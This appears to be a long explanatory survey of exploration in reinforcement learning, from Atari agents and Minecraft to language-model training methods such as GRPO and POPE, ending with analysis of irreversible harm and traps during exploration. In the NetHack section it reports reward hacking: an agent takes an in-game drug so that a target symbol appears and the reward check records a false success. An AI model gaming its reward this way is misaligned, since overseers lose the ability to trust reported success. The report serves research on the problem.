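1. Keep an archive of the places reached so far, and how to reach each one. A "place" can be a shrunken, blurred version of the screen, so that similar screens count as one.
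2. Pick a place from the archive, favouring those with few visits. One possible weight is 1/√(n + 1) after n visits.
3. Return there without exploring, either by loading a saved copy of the game or by repeating the recorded actions.
4. Act at random from there for a while, and add any new places to the archive.

Afterwards, a policy can learn to imitate the best recorded runs, so that it also succeeds when the game varies.

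Suppose the robot in the lock with 20 signed junctions and two streets at each could jump straight to any junction it had already reached. If it started each attempt at a random one of these junctions and then drove at random, it would need at most about 420 attempts on average to make a delivery, compared with about a million if it always started at the depot. The gain disappears in the lock without signs, because all the junctions would count as one place. The method also needs a reliable way to return to a junction, and a robot in a real town can't reload a saved state as a simulator can.

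*On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2021) gives Go-Explore's score on *Montezuma's Revenge* as 400,000. Better exploration explains only part of the increase over RND's 8,152. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) places Go-Explore among methods that sidestep the exploration problem by using handcrafted features, knowledge of the particular game or privileged pre-training.

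### Do the bonuses help in other games?

Ali Taïga and colleagues tested how much of the progress came from the bonuses themselves. They trained every method for 200 million frames with the same learner, Rainbow (an improved DQN). On *Montezuma's Revenge*, RND did no better than two versions of the older pseudo-counts. All three averaged close to 5,000 points, far above ε-greedy.

That advantage did not carry over. On the six other Atari games that researchers had classed as hard to explore because of sparse rewards, the bonuses did no better than ε-greedy, and on *Gravitar* they did clearly worse. Across 60 games, they improved some scores and reduced others by about as much. Methods that did best on *Montezuma's Revenge* tended to do worse on the rest. These scores after 50 million frames show the range:

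| Game | ε-greedy | Pseudo-counts (CTS) | RND | Noisy networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 553 | 2,550 | 2,790 | 2,493 |
| *Gravitar* | 1,148 | 636 | 991 | 904 |
| *Seaquest* | 4,916 | 19,228 | 5,037 | 4,433 |
| *Battle Zone* | 30,960 | 16,167 | 31,272 | 30,607 |
| *Asterix* | 5,722 | 4,959 | 6,489 | 13,982 |

Noisy networks add adjustable random noise to the learner's weights and use no bonus. They were the only method in the comparison that improved on ε-greedy by a significant margin across the 60 games.

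Choosing β on *Montezuma's Revenge*, as researchers usually do, does not seem to explain the result, which was broadly the same when Ali Taïga and colleagues retuned two of the bonuses on five easier games. Training for a billion frames did not help on the hard games, except for RND on *Montezuma's Revenge*. The comparison leaves out other techniques that Burda and colleagues combined with RND, so it tests the bonus alone, not the best system that includes it.

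In a game where random actions already find plenty of rewards, a novelty bonus pulls the learner towards new screens and away from points. This fits Laidlaw and colleagues' finding that a little lookahead on top of random play is enough for many Atari games.

Second, how much exploration a task needs depends on the learner. Researchers had called the six other games "hard exploration" because DQN with ε-greedy failed at them, but Rainbow with ε-greedy does much better. Ali Taïga and colleagues suggest one reason is that Rainbow replays its most informative experiences more often, so it may learn from a rare success without repeating it many times.

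### Agent57: learning how much to explore

If no single amount of exploration suits every game, the learner can adjust the amount as it goes. Agent57, which Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues built at DeepMind, trains 32 policies at once. They range from purely exploitative to very exploratory, and each has its own weight β on the bonus and its own discount factor, which sets how much distant rewards count. The bonus combines two kinds of novelty:

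r_int = r_episodic × min{max{α, 1}, 5}.

The first factor compares the screen with others from the same episode and fades quickly during the episode. The factor α comes from RND and fades slowly over training. A screen that is new to the agent can therefore earn up to five times the usual bonus, while a familiar one still earns some bonus if the agent has not yet seen it in this episode.

A bandit algorithm then chooses which of the 32 policies to run in each episode. Its reward is the game score without any bonus. It uses a version of UCB based only on recent episodes, because the policies keep changing as they learn. An exploratory policy can be the best choice early on and a poor one later, and the bandit shifts its choices accordingly.

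In 2020 Agent57 became the first deep reinforcement learning agent to beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 games in the usual Atari set. Two strong earlier agents that did not use novelty bonuses, MuZero and R2D2, had beaten it on 51 and 52. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) lists Agent57's scores after 90 billion frames per game, about 48 years of continuous play. On *Alien*, Agent57 had 3,094 points after a billion frames and 252,890 after 90 billion. MEME, the successor agent in that paper, scored 41,049 after only 200 million. Much of the experience Agent57 needed was therefore due to its training method rather than the games.

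### Diamonds in Minecraft

*Minecraft* has a chain of tasks much like the lock. To get a diamond, the player must collect wood, make a wooden pickaxe to mine stone, make a stone pickaxe to mine iron, smelt the iron, make an iron pickaxe and find a diamond underground. In 2025 Hafner and colleagues reported in *Nature* that DreamerV3 was the first algorithm to collect diamonds from scratch, without human demonstrations or a hand-designed curriculum. It trained for 100 million steps, or about 58 days of play at 20 steps per second.

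DreamerV3 learns a model of the game and improves its policy mostly on sequences that the model generates, so it learns more from each real step. It has no novelty bonus and relies on a small entropy bonus for exploration. However, the task rewarded the agent the first time it reached each of 12 milestones in an episode on the way to the diamond. As with the lock that counts correct streets, such rewards turn one long search into a series of short ones. The result shows that a learner can complete a long chain of milestones with little deliberate exploration when each one is rewarded, but it doesn't show how DreamerV3 would do with a reward only for the diamond.

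### NetHack and Craftax in 2025 and 2026

*NetHack* is a harder game that was still an unsolved benchmark in April 2026, according to *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (2026). It is a text-based game in which the dungeon is different each time and death is permanent. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) reports that people often need years to win it for the first time, even with outside guides.

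Progress in *NetHack* is also hard to measure. *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* explains that an agent can raise its score without exploring the dungeon, by staying on the first level and killing weak enemies as they appear. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026), a study of language-model agents, therefore also reports a measure of progress towards winning.

*Craftax* combines ideas from *NetHack* with *Crafter*, a simple two-dimensional game with 22 achievements. *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how those achievements form chains up to eight levels deep that end with a diamond. *Craftax* adds more items and enemies, and nine floors. *Multi-Agent Craftax* (November 2025) reported that the best agent, from 2024, averaged only 18 per cent of the maximum reward. *CODE-SHARP* (February 2026) stated that, as far as its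 authors knew, no trained algorithm had got beyond the first four floors. One of these floors is completely dark until the agent places torches, and diamonds make up about 0.5 per cent of the blocks there.

Results are much lower when the agent has little experience. *Identifiable Token Correspondence for World Models* (2026) reported 7.09 per cent of the maximum reward after a million interactions, more than the two earlier methods in its comparison.

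Some recent methods get their exploration bonus from a language model, which already encodes some knowledge of what progress in a game looks like. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes Motif, a 2024 method by Klissarov and colleagues that trains a reward model on a language model's judgements of *NetHack* play. One test task was to reach a character called the Oracle, which earlier methods often failed to do. The agent learned to take a hallucinogenic drug in the game, which made the Oracle's symbol appear next to it. The environment's reward function checked only for that symbol, so it recorded a success. Earlier algorithms had not found this loophole, which suggests that better exploration can also make a learner better at finding flaws in its reward.

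## Language models: exploring from a trained starting point

DreamerV3 began with a network that had never seen *Minecraft*, whereas a language model begins reinforcement learning after pretraining on a vast amount of text. This pretrained model, called the base model, can already write plausible proofs and programs. It picks each token (a word or piece of a word) at random from a probability distribution, so its attempts at the same problem differ. In most current methods, this sampling is the only exploration, and how much a problem needs depends mainly on how often the attempts succeed.

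### Learning from a group of attempts

The reward usually comes from an automatic check, such as comparing a final answer with the known one or running a program's tests. A widely used algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), samples N rollouts of each problem from the current policy and gives each a reward r of 1 or 0. The advantage of rollout i is its reward minus the group's average:

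A_i = r_i − (r_1 + … + r_N)/N.

The update makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight rollouts are correct, the average reward is 0.25, so the correct ones get an advantage of 0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. Many versions also divide the advantages by the group's standard deviation.

If all eight answers are wrong, every advantage is zero, so the update from that problem is zero too, as Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) point out in *POPE*. The same happens when all eight are right. The robot in the signed lock ruled out a street with every failure, but GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every answer is wrong.

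The pass rate p is the probability that one rollout solves the problem. A group of N rollouts contains at least one success with probability

1 − (1 − p)^N.

| Pass rate | N = 8 | N = 64 | N = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 57% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 8% | 47% | over 99.9% |
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 6% | 64% |
| 0.0001 | 0.08% | 0.6% | 10% |

Each result also carries little information when the pass rate is low. On average, one pass/fail result carries

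−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits, which is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and about 0.011 bits at p = 0.001. It therefore takes nearly 90 results at the lower rate to carry as much information as one at the higher rate. Most of that information comes from the rare successes. At p = 0.001, a success carries about 10 bits and a failure about 0.0014.

### The same problem can be hard for one model and easy for another

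Lu, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *MagicBeanStalk*, measured how common the no-signal groups are. They pooled about 78,000 open-source maths problems and sampled eight rollouts of each from gpt-oss-120b, with a limit of 32,000 tokens per rollout. Only 12.2 per cent of the problems produced both right and wrong answers. The model failed every time on 6.3 per cent and succeeded every time on the other 81.5 per cent, so most of the uninformative problems were too easy. Qu and colleagues report the opposite problem in a smaller model, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which failed all 32 attempts on more than half the problems in a common training set.

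Lu and colleagues then set aside most of the easy problems and varied the model and the token limit. Changing the model moved 32.3 per cent of the remaining problems between three classes: never solved, sometimes solved and always solved. Keeping the model but raising the token limit from 16,000 to 64,000 reduced the never-solved share from 33.1 to 10.6 per cent, so many of the problems that looked hard just needed longer answers.

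The label also depends on the number of attempts. A model with a pass rate of 0.1 on a problem will fail eight times in a row 43 per cent of the time, and even with a pass rate of 0.01 it has a 28 per cent chance of failing 128 times in a row. Qu and colleagues built a set of hard problems on which their base model had failed in all 128 attempts, yet in a later test it solved 7.4 per cent of them within 16 attempts.

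### Coverage

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, examine how the cost of exploration depends on the base model. Their learner maximises the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the base model, a penalty that keeps the policy from drifting too far. If π_ref is the base model and π* is the best policy under this objective, the coverage coefficient is

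C = the largest value of π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over all prompts x and responses y.

The coverage coefficient C is roughly the number of responses the learner has to draw from the base model before a good one turns up, so a low C means good coverage. Suppose the reward is 1 or 0, the pass rate p is 0.001 and β is 0.1. The best policy multiplies the base model's probability of every correct response by e^(1/β), about 22,000, then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. It succeeds on 96 per cent of attempts, and C is about 957, which is close to 1/p.

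Foster and colleagues count two costs separately: reward queries, each of which gets one response marked, and samples from the model.

| Method | Reward queries | Samples from the model |
|---|---|---|
| Passive exploration (online DPO) | at least on the order of C | at least on the order of C |
| Active exploration (XPO) | at most on the order of d² ln(1/δ)/ε² | at least on the order of C; no efficient version known |
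| SpannerSampling | polynomial in d, 1/β and 1/ε | polynomial in C and the number of reward queries |

If the maximum reward is R, the lower bounds in the table stop growing once C reaches e^(R/β).

A passive learner receives rewards only for responses its current policy generates. If that policy has poor coverage, the learner needs many reward queries, because it must have about C responses scored before one is likely to be good.

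Active exploration avoids this problem by generalising from features, as the robot did with unfamiliar streets. If the reward is a weighted sum of d known features of the prompt and response, marking a response with unfamiliar features helps the learner estimate the weights, even if the response is poor. The number of marks it needs then depends on d, not on C.

The learner still has to find a good response, and it can do so only by sampling. Foster and colleagues prove that any algorithm limited to sampling needs on the order of C samples, even if it can sample from every policy it might train. Their algorithm, SpannerSampling, keeps the number of reward queries small by using extra samples from the base model to narrow the search. They show that methods that explore only with the policies they are training cannot match SpannerSampling in polynomial time. The theorems cover a simplified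 model in which only the last layer learns.

### Choosing which attempts to check

Saving reward queries is worthwhile when checking an answer costs much more than generating it. Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, tested a simple way to do so. Their method, RepExp, first samples a large pool of responses, then picks a varied subset to check. It describes each response by a list of numbers h, the average of the model's internal activations while it processes the text. It scores a candidate's novelty as

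hᵀ(λI + sum of h_j h_jᵀ over the responses already chosen)⁻¹h,

where λ is a small constant and I is the identity matrix. If λ = 1 and RepExp has already chosen nine responses with the same h of length 1, another such response scores 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1. A response whose h has length 1 but points at right angles to the others scores 1. The score works like a visit count that also applies to similar responses.

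Tuyls and colleagues sampled 2,048 protein sequences for each of many lengths, and used a structure-prediction program instead of a laboratory test to check whether a sequence was a plausible protein. They had to check 240.3 sequences on average to find one when choosing at random, but only 6.7 when using RepExp. In maths and programming, RepExp made checking more than 50 per cent more efficient on four task sets for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The gains were largest on the hardest questions, reaching a factor of three on the hardest puzzles for one model.

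RepExp doesn't save computation, because the model has to generate the whole pool first. It also relies on the model's internal representations of its responses. It didn't help the weakest models and sometimes made their results worse. It also didn't help when the pool was sampled at high temperature, perhaps because incoherent text looks novel too.

### New abilities or sharper old ones?

In 2025 Yue and colleagues argued that reinforcement learning with checkable rewards mostly makes a model more reliable at what its base model could already do. They based the argument on pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) define sharpening as a rise in pass@1 while pass@k for large k changes little or falls. If pass@k for large k rises too, they call it expansion.

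Suppose a base model solves one problem on 50 per cent of its attempts and another on 1 per cent. Its average pass@1 is 25.5 per cent and its average pass@256 is 96 per cent. If training raises the first success rate to 100 per cent and lowers the second to 0, both averages become 50 per cent. Training has then improved the results for a user who asks once but worsened them for a user who can check 256 attempts.

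When Tuyls and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO, its pass@k beat the base model's at small k but fell below it at large k. They then added a novelty bonus based on how much each rollout differed from the rest of its group, and the resulting model matched or exceeded the base model's pass@k at large k. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, its pass@80 matched the pass@256 of the model trained without the bonus. Its answers were also less likely under the base model than the other model's answers were. This shows that the answers were unusual, but it is weaker evidence of a new ability than a higher pass@k.

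Bansal and colleagues trace sharpening to the fine-tuning on worked solutions that usually precedes reinforcement learning. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and saved copies along the way. On grade-school maths problems, applying reinforcement learning directly to a saved copy raised both pass@1 and pass@32, while applying it after fine-tuning raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. They suggest that the fine-tuned model had already seen solutions to the same questions, which left less to discover.

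This is evidence against the view that reinforcement learning always sharpens, but it doesn't settle the dispute. A model with a base pass rate of 0.003 on a problem solves it within 32 attempts only 9 per cent of the time, so reinforcement learning can still raise pass@32 by making a rare success common. The earliest successful copy, taken after 4 billion tokens, improved from about 2 to 18 per cent on pass@1. However, some runs from copies that early failed, and the reported figures come from the successful runs.

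Pass@k is also an imperfect measure of ability. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, a model that guesses at random has a 23 per cent chance of getting it right at least once in 256 attempts. A model that samples from its full distribution gives every possible text a nonzero probability, so it could in principle produce any correct solution. The practical question is whether training finds solutions that the base model produces too rarely to appear in any feasible number of samples.

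Pretraining seems to strongly influence the answer. On harder, competition-style problems, direct reinforcement learning did worse than the usual sequence of fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematical text to pretraining narrowed the difference and substantially raised the gain from reinforcement learning, but making the model four times as large did not. The theory of coverage would predict these results if the extra text made good solutions more likely under the base model.

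### Entropy collapse

Early in training, a model's rollouts can become nearly identical. Researchers call this entropy collapse, because the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities falls sharply. *IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the main way training fails on problems the base model already solves often.

A one-step example shows how the narrowing happens. Suppose a model picks method A with probability 0.60, method B with probability 0.05 and a wrong method with probability 0.35. Both A and B always give the right answer, so the average reward is 0.65. If softmax turns preferences into probabilities, the average update to the preference for a method is proportional to

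(its probability) × (its reward − the average reward).

This is 0.60 × 0.35 = 0.21 for A and 0.05 × 0.35 = 0.0175 for B. The two are equally good, but the preference for A grows 12 times as fast because the learner tries A 12 times as often. The loss of variety does no harm on this problem, but it does if only B can solve the next one.

Entropy bonuses are the usual remedy. On problems that the base model solved on 30 to 60 per cent of attempts, Cheng and colleagues got the best reward by combining an entropy bonus with a penalty for drifting from the base model. On harder problems, which the base model solved at most once in 16 attempts, the same settings made training unstable, and reducing the pressure to explore by removing both terms worked better.

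### Why randomness in each token is not enough

Qu and colleagues tested several common remedies on the hard set described above. Plain reinforcement learning eventually solved a small fraction of the problems. An entropy bonus did no better, and the randomness of the model's output grew out of control. Loosening the limit on how much one update can raise the probability of a rare correct rollout had much the same effect.

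Randomly changing individual tokens does little to find a new line of argument and can spoil a good one. If every token in a 1,000-token solution has a 0.5 per cent chance of introducing a fatal mistake, only 0.7 per cent of otherwise correct solutions stay correct. Qu and colleagues add that a single large training update towards a rare success makes the model less sure of its usual tokens without teaching it the whole new solution. This makes the next rollouts more random, and the effect builds up.

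Another remedy is to train on pass@k directly, rewarding the group if it contains at least one success. Since pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance that a single rollout succeeds, it provides no signal on problems where p is zero. When a rollout succeeds, this objective also gives some credit to the failed rollouts in its group, which weakens the contrast between right and wrong. In the experiments, larger k made the results worse.

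Adding easier problems did not help either. Practice tasks helped in the hallway example because each one ended where the next began, but unrelated maths problems may not share any steps. Qu and colleagues found that training improved performance on the easy problems first and then slowed down on the hard ones, an effect known as ray interference. In a test with one easy and one hard problem, an unrelated easy problem greatly delayed learning on the hard one, while a closely related one did less harm.

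### Starting partway through a solution

POPE (privileged on-policy exploration) gives the model the beginning of a human-written solution and asks it to continue. For each problem, POPE uses the shortest opening from which the base model succeeds at least once. If no opening works, it uses a random one shorter than a quarter of the solution. Half the training prompts include the opening, and the other half contain only the problem. Training reinforces the model's own successful continuations and never teaches it to copy the human's text.

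In the lock with two streets at each of 20 junctions, this is like carrying the robot past the first ten junctions. Driving randomly from there, it succeeds once in 1,024 attempts instead of once in about a million. Go-Explore benefited similarly from returning to places it had already reached, but POPE needs a person to have found the route first.

The table shows results on the 256 hard training problems.

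| Training | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.6% | 7.4% |
| Hard problems | 13.6% | 32.9% |
| Hard problems and 256 easy ones | 8.2% | 23.8% |
| Hard problems and 1,000 easy ones | 2.2% | 25.1% |
| POPE | 15.5% | 42.5% |
| POPE and 1,000 easy problems | 14.0% | 36.4% |
| Imitating the full human solutions | 2.0% | 12.4% |

Plain reinforcement learning made progress here because some of the problems had small but non-zero pass rates. POPE improved pass@16 most, so it mainly increased the number of problems the model could solve at least once in 16 attempts. It also protected progress on the hard problems from the effect of training on easy ones. The benefit on new problems was uneven. With 1,000 easy problems in the training mix, POPE raised pass@1 from 37.0 to 40.5 per cent on HMMT 2025, a difficult competition, but only from 61.9 to 62.0 per cent on AIME 2025.

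The model still has to learn to solve problems without the opening. Qu and colleagues argue that guided training helps with this because reasoning models often go back over earlier steps, so a guided rollout also covers ideas that the model could reach unaided. To test this, they told the model not to repeat or rephrase anything in the opening. As they predicted, it then did better on guided problems and worse on unguided ones. All the main experiments used one 4-billion-parameter model. They expect that an opening may not be enough when the model lacks the necessary knowledge.

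Lu and colleagues' method, MagicBeanStalk, builds new problems instead. Stronger models break a hard problem into simpler parts, write new versions of the parts and combine them into new problems that need similar reasoning. The method keeps a problem only if the model in training solves it on one to seven of eight attempts, with at least one correct answer inside the token limit. In a preliminary test on 98 hard problems, showing the model one simpler subproblem with its solution let it solve 78 of them at least once in the sampled attempts.

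Training gpt-oss-120b on the new problems raised its average score on eight maths benchmarks from 61.2 to 69.8. Training on the full set of 78,000 problems added only 1.1 points, and training on its best filtered subset added 5.8. In a separate comparison, training on a strong model's variations of the original problems gave a score of 63.9, slightly below the 65.3 from training on the originals, while MagicBeanStalk reached 69.2. The gain therefore depended on how the method built the problems as well as on their difficulty. Like POPE, the method gets much of its exploration from outside the learner, because it needs models that can already solve the hard problems.

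### Exploring among strategies

A model can also vary its plan without outside help. Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration*, trained agents on multi-step tasks. Before each action, the model writes a short strategy. It samples the strategy at a high temperature and the action at a lower one, so that its plans vary but it carries each one out carefully. In some rollouts, it also sees a strategy that failed earlier on the same task and has to criticise it and propose another.

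In one task on a simulated phone, the agent had to change a new file's type using a drop-down menu. With ordinary sampling, the agent tapped slightly different points on the file name in 16 attempts at this step. With sampled strategies, its taps were spread over the dialogue box, and one opened the menu.

On a set of hard programming problems, the base model solved 69 per cent at least once in 2,048 attempts. After GRPO training, the model solved 64 per cent on a single attempt. With strategy-guided exploration it reached 73 per cent, above the base model's ceiling. Pass@1 also passed that ceiling in a simulated household, though not in the phone tasks or in a set of tasks using software tools. The trained agents did better on unseen tasks in all four settings:

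| Setting | Base model | GRPO | Strategy-guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 13.5% | 22.0% | 29.2% |
| Phone | 16.7% | 21.9% | 36.7% |
| Household | 42.6% | 46.0% | 60.8% |
| Software tools | 47.8% | 49.3% | 66.6% |

This is some of the more direct evidence that training can go beyond sharpening. But the comparison with 2,048 base-model attempts isn't quite even, because those attempts were independent, while the learner could use its earlier failures, including error messages from failed programs. The method also needs a capable starting model. On problems that a 4-billion-parameter model had failed 256 times, the method helped models with 4 and 8 billion parameters but barely helped one with 600 million, which solved almost nothing with or without it.

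### How many rollouts per problem?

With a fixed budget of rollouts, a developer can sample more for each problem, include more problems in each update or make more updates. Cheng and colleagues write the budget as

total rollouts = problems per update × N × number of updates.

They spent about 120,000 GPU-hours testing different divisions. The best number of rollouts per problem, N, rose with the budget and then levelled off. With 32 problems per update, an N of 512 gave the best results on the easy set at large budgets. On the hard set, the best N levelled off sooner, and 512 did worse than smaller values. With a large N, much of the budget went to problems the model never solved, while a smaller N allowed more updates on problems where it was already making some progress.

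The best N also depended on the goal. On hard problems, larger groups were better for solving each problem at least once in four attempts, and smaller groups were better for solving it on all four. On easy problems the reverse was true. The N that gives the highest average reward on the hard set is therefore a compromise between solving new problems and becoming reliable on ones the model can already solve.

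Bansal and colleagues ran a simpler comparison, with 5 or 64 rollouts per problem and a 1-billion-parameter model. Both settings reached similar final scores. Larger groups learned more from each problem, but smaller ones used less computation, especially on the hard training set. The two studies agree that harder problems can favour fewer rollouts each when the goal is a high average score, but they disagree about coverage:

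| | Cheng and colleagues | Bansal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of "hard" | base model solves at most 1 in 16 | base model solves at most 8 in 64 |
| Values of N | powers of two from 8 | 5 and 64 |
| Better for average score on hard data | smaller N than on easy data | 5 |
| Better for at least one success | larger N (four attempts) | 5 (eight attempts) |

The definitions may explain part of the disagreement. At a pass rate of 8 in 64, a group of five rollouts contains at least one success 49 per cent of the time, so small groups still give a regular signal. At a pass rate of 0.01, that falls to 5 per cent. The tests also differed. Bansal and colleagues measured success on a standard set of grade-school problems, while Cheng and colleagues used held-out problems as hard as the training ones.

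If a model trains on a single problem it has never solved, group size does not affect how many rollouts the first success takes, because groups without a success leave the policy unchanged. At a pass rate of 0.001, 1,024 rollouts have a 64 per cent chance of including a success, whether they form one group or 128 groups of eight. Group size matters when the model also trains on other problems, because their updates change the policy between groups. The model may learn something useful for the unsolved problem from these updates, or interference may lower its pass rate further. Cheng and colleagues found that larger groups spread progress more evenly across problems, and they give this as the reason for using more rollouts when the budget allows.

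## Why exploration can cause harm that learning cannot undo

A wrong proof costs a language model only computing time, and a wrong turn in the combination lock only sent the robot back to the depot. Elsewhere, a single trial can do lasting damage. The safety argument about exploration has four steps:

1. A learner has to try actions whose effects it does not know.
2. Some effects are irreversible.
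3. A harder task can require more of these trials.
4. The chance of at least one irreversible harm therefore rises with the difficulty of the task.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) lists safe exploration among five practical research problems about accidents in machine learning. A bad exploratory move in an Atari game loses some points, whereas one by a robot helicopter may fly it into the ground. The paper notes that common methods such as ε-greedy and R-max do nothing to avoid such outcomes.

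### How the risk adds up

If every trial has the same probability q of irreversible harm, and the trials are independent, the chance of at least one such harm in N trials is

1 − (1 − q)^N.

With q = 1 in 10,000, the risk of harm is 5.8 per cent over 600 trials, which is about the number of trips needed on each route, by Hoeffding's inequality, to tell success rates of 50 and 60 per cent apart. The risk passes 50 per cent after about 6,900 trials. Over a million trials, about as many as random driving needs to make one delivery in the 20-junction lock, the chance of avoiding harm is e^(−100), which is effectively zero.

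| Risk per trial | 21 trials | 600 trials | 1 million trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 5.8% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in a million | 0.002% | 0.06% | 63% |
| 1 in 100 million | under 0.001% | under 0.001% | 1% |

A robot that remembers where each street led needs at most 21 trials in the same lock, so exploring better can reduce the risk as much as taking safer actions can. A learner that needs a million trials would have to make each one 10,000 times safer to bring its total risk down to 1 per cent.

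### Where the formula misleads

The trials may not be independent. Suppose the only danger is a bridge that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being too weak for the robot, and that a bridge that holds once will always hold. A million crossings are then no riskier than one. Or suppose, less extremely, that half of all towns are perfectly safe and each trip in the other half has a 2 in 10,000 chance of disaster. The average risk per trip is still 1 in 10,000, and the risk over 600 trips is still close to 6 per cent, but the risk over a million trips is 50 per cent instead of nearly 100. The formula is therefore fairly reliable for short runs, but for long ones it matters a great deal whether the risk on each trip is independent of the others.

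The danger may also change as the learner gains experience. If the risk on the nth trial is q/n, where q is 1 in 10,000, the total risk over a million trials is 0.14 per cent. If the risk instead falls to one in a million and stays there, the total over the same number of trials is at least 63 per cent.

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, found that the danger can level off above zero. They counted certain outcomes in three Atari games as catastrophes, such as losing a life on the first level of *Road Runner*. Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Agents penalized for each catastrophe caused far fewer, but their rate did not appear to be approaching zero. In *Pong* and *Road Runner*, the penalty was larger than the total reward an agent could get in an episode, so causing a catastrophe was never worthwhile.

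Saunders and colleagues traced the remaining catastrophes in *Pong* to forgetting, because the agent had to cause one from time to time to relearn how bad it was. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) reported the same pattern even in toy problems. A plausible reason is that a network that has long avoided a danger has little recent data about it. An agent in a game can relearn from another catastrophe, but a robot that has destroyed itself can't.

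Learning can also increase the danger. The novelty-seeking agent in *Montezuma's Revenge* started jumping over a moving skull only after it had learned to collect the rewards it could reach.

Finally, a task can be difficult without being dangerous. Telling apart two routes with success rates of 79 and 80 per cent can take tens of thousands of trips, all of them harmless if both routes follow ordinary streets. Difficulty raises N, while q depends on what the actions can do. Late consequences affect both, because they make it harder for the learner to tell which action earned a reward and to see harm coming. Saunders and colleagues point out that by the time an agent is about to lose a point in *Pong*, it often can't prevent the loss, because the decisive mistake came hundreds of frames earlier.

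### Traps, and the usual assumption that there are none

A trap is a state from which the learner can't return to where it could do well. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two states and two actions. As long as the agent takes *a*, it stays in the first state and earns 1 per step. If it takes *b*, it moves to the second state and earns 0 forever, whatever it does. A twin environment is identical except that *a* and *b* are swapped.

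An agent that doesn't know which of the two environments it is in can't learn safely. If it chooses *a* first with probability p, then over T steps it loses on average at least about (1 − p)T in the first environment and pT in the second, so it loses at least about T/2 in one of them. Over 10,000 steps that is about 5,000, while the worst-case loss for a two-option bandit is around 141, ignoring constants. More data can't help because the agent can't undo a wrong first action. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) credits a similar example, in which one action leads to "heaven" and the other to "hell", to a 2005 book by Marcus Hutter.

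Most guarantees for reinforcement learning assume that this problem doesn't arise. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that nearly all of learning theory explicitly or implicitly assumes a learner can recover from any error. The assumption has three common forms.

Researchers often assume that the environment is ergodic, meaning the learner can get from any state to any other by following some policy. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, observe that this assumption is presented as a harmless technicality, although it rarely holds in practice. A robot helicopter can't recover by itself from a crash, and most physical systems would break before they had explored much. Human learners allow for this. A novice helicopter pilot barely lifts off before landing again, staying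 low enough to land safely by simply switching the helicopter off.

UCBVI's guarantee depends on a reset, with every episode starting afresh. In the 20-junction lock, a wrong street leads the robot back to the depot. If every wrong street ended in a river instead, the robot would survive and reach the customer only by guessing right 20 times in a row, a chance of one in 1,048,576. Remembering would not help, because the robot could not try again after a mistake.

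The last form redefines regret to measure only how well the learner does from its present position, not how it got there. A robot at the bottom of the river is doing as well as any robot could from there, so it accumulates no further regret.

These assumptions suit simulators and games, where failure does little harm, but Kosoy points out that they do not suit a spacecraft or a surgical robot that nobody can train adequately in simulation. She adds that algorithms with low regret in this forgiving sense, across sufficiently general classes of environments, eventually enter every trap they encounter.

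### An agent that has to try everything

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives the most general negative result. The agent acts in a single run without resets. Its environment can be any whose probabilities a computer could calculate, including ones with infinitely many states or with rules that change over time.

They measure the value of a policy after a history h by its expected future reward, discounted and scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Write V*(h) for the best value achievable from there and V(h) for the agent's own. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment,

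V*(h) − V(h) → 0

with probability 1 as the history grows longer. This asks less than low regret does, because V*(h) starts from wherever the agent has ended up, even if that is a trap. Cohen and colleagues regard their theorem as more substantial for that reason, since even such a forgiving standard turns out to be fatal.

The theorem also assumes that no course of action in the true environment can bring the agent's value arbitrarily close to 1, an assumption called No Heaven. The agent can receive the maximum reward again and again, but not almost all the time from some point onwards. Otherwise, it might recognise that it had nothing left to gain and stop exploring.

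The proof compares two worlds. Take any plan, such as driving into the canal, and any situation that keeps recurring, such as passing the canal bank. Suppose the agent tries the plan there nine times and never again. A second world matches the real one until the tenth attempt, after which every reward is the maximum for ever. This second world is computable, so the agent has to approach optimal behaviour there too. Because it never makes the tenth attempt, it sees the same things in both worlds and so acts the same way. In the second world it therefore keeps passing up a value of 1 for something lower, which contradicts asymptotic optimality. So the agent must make a tenth attempt and, by the same reasoning, an eleventh, and so on without end.

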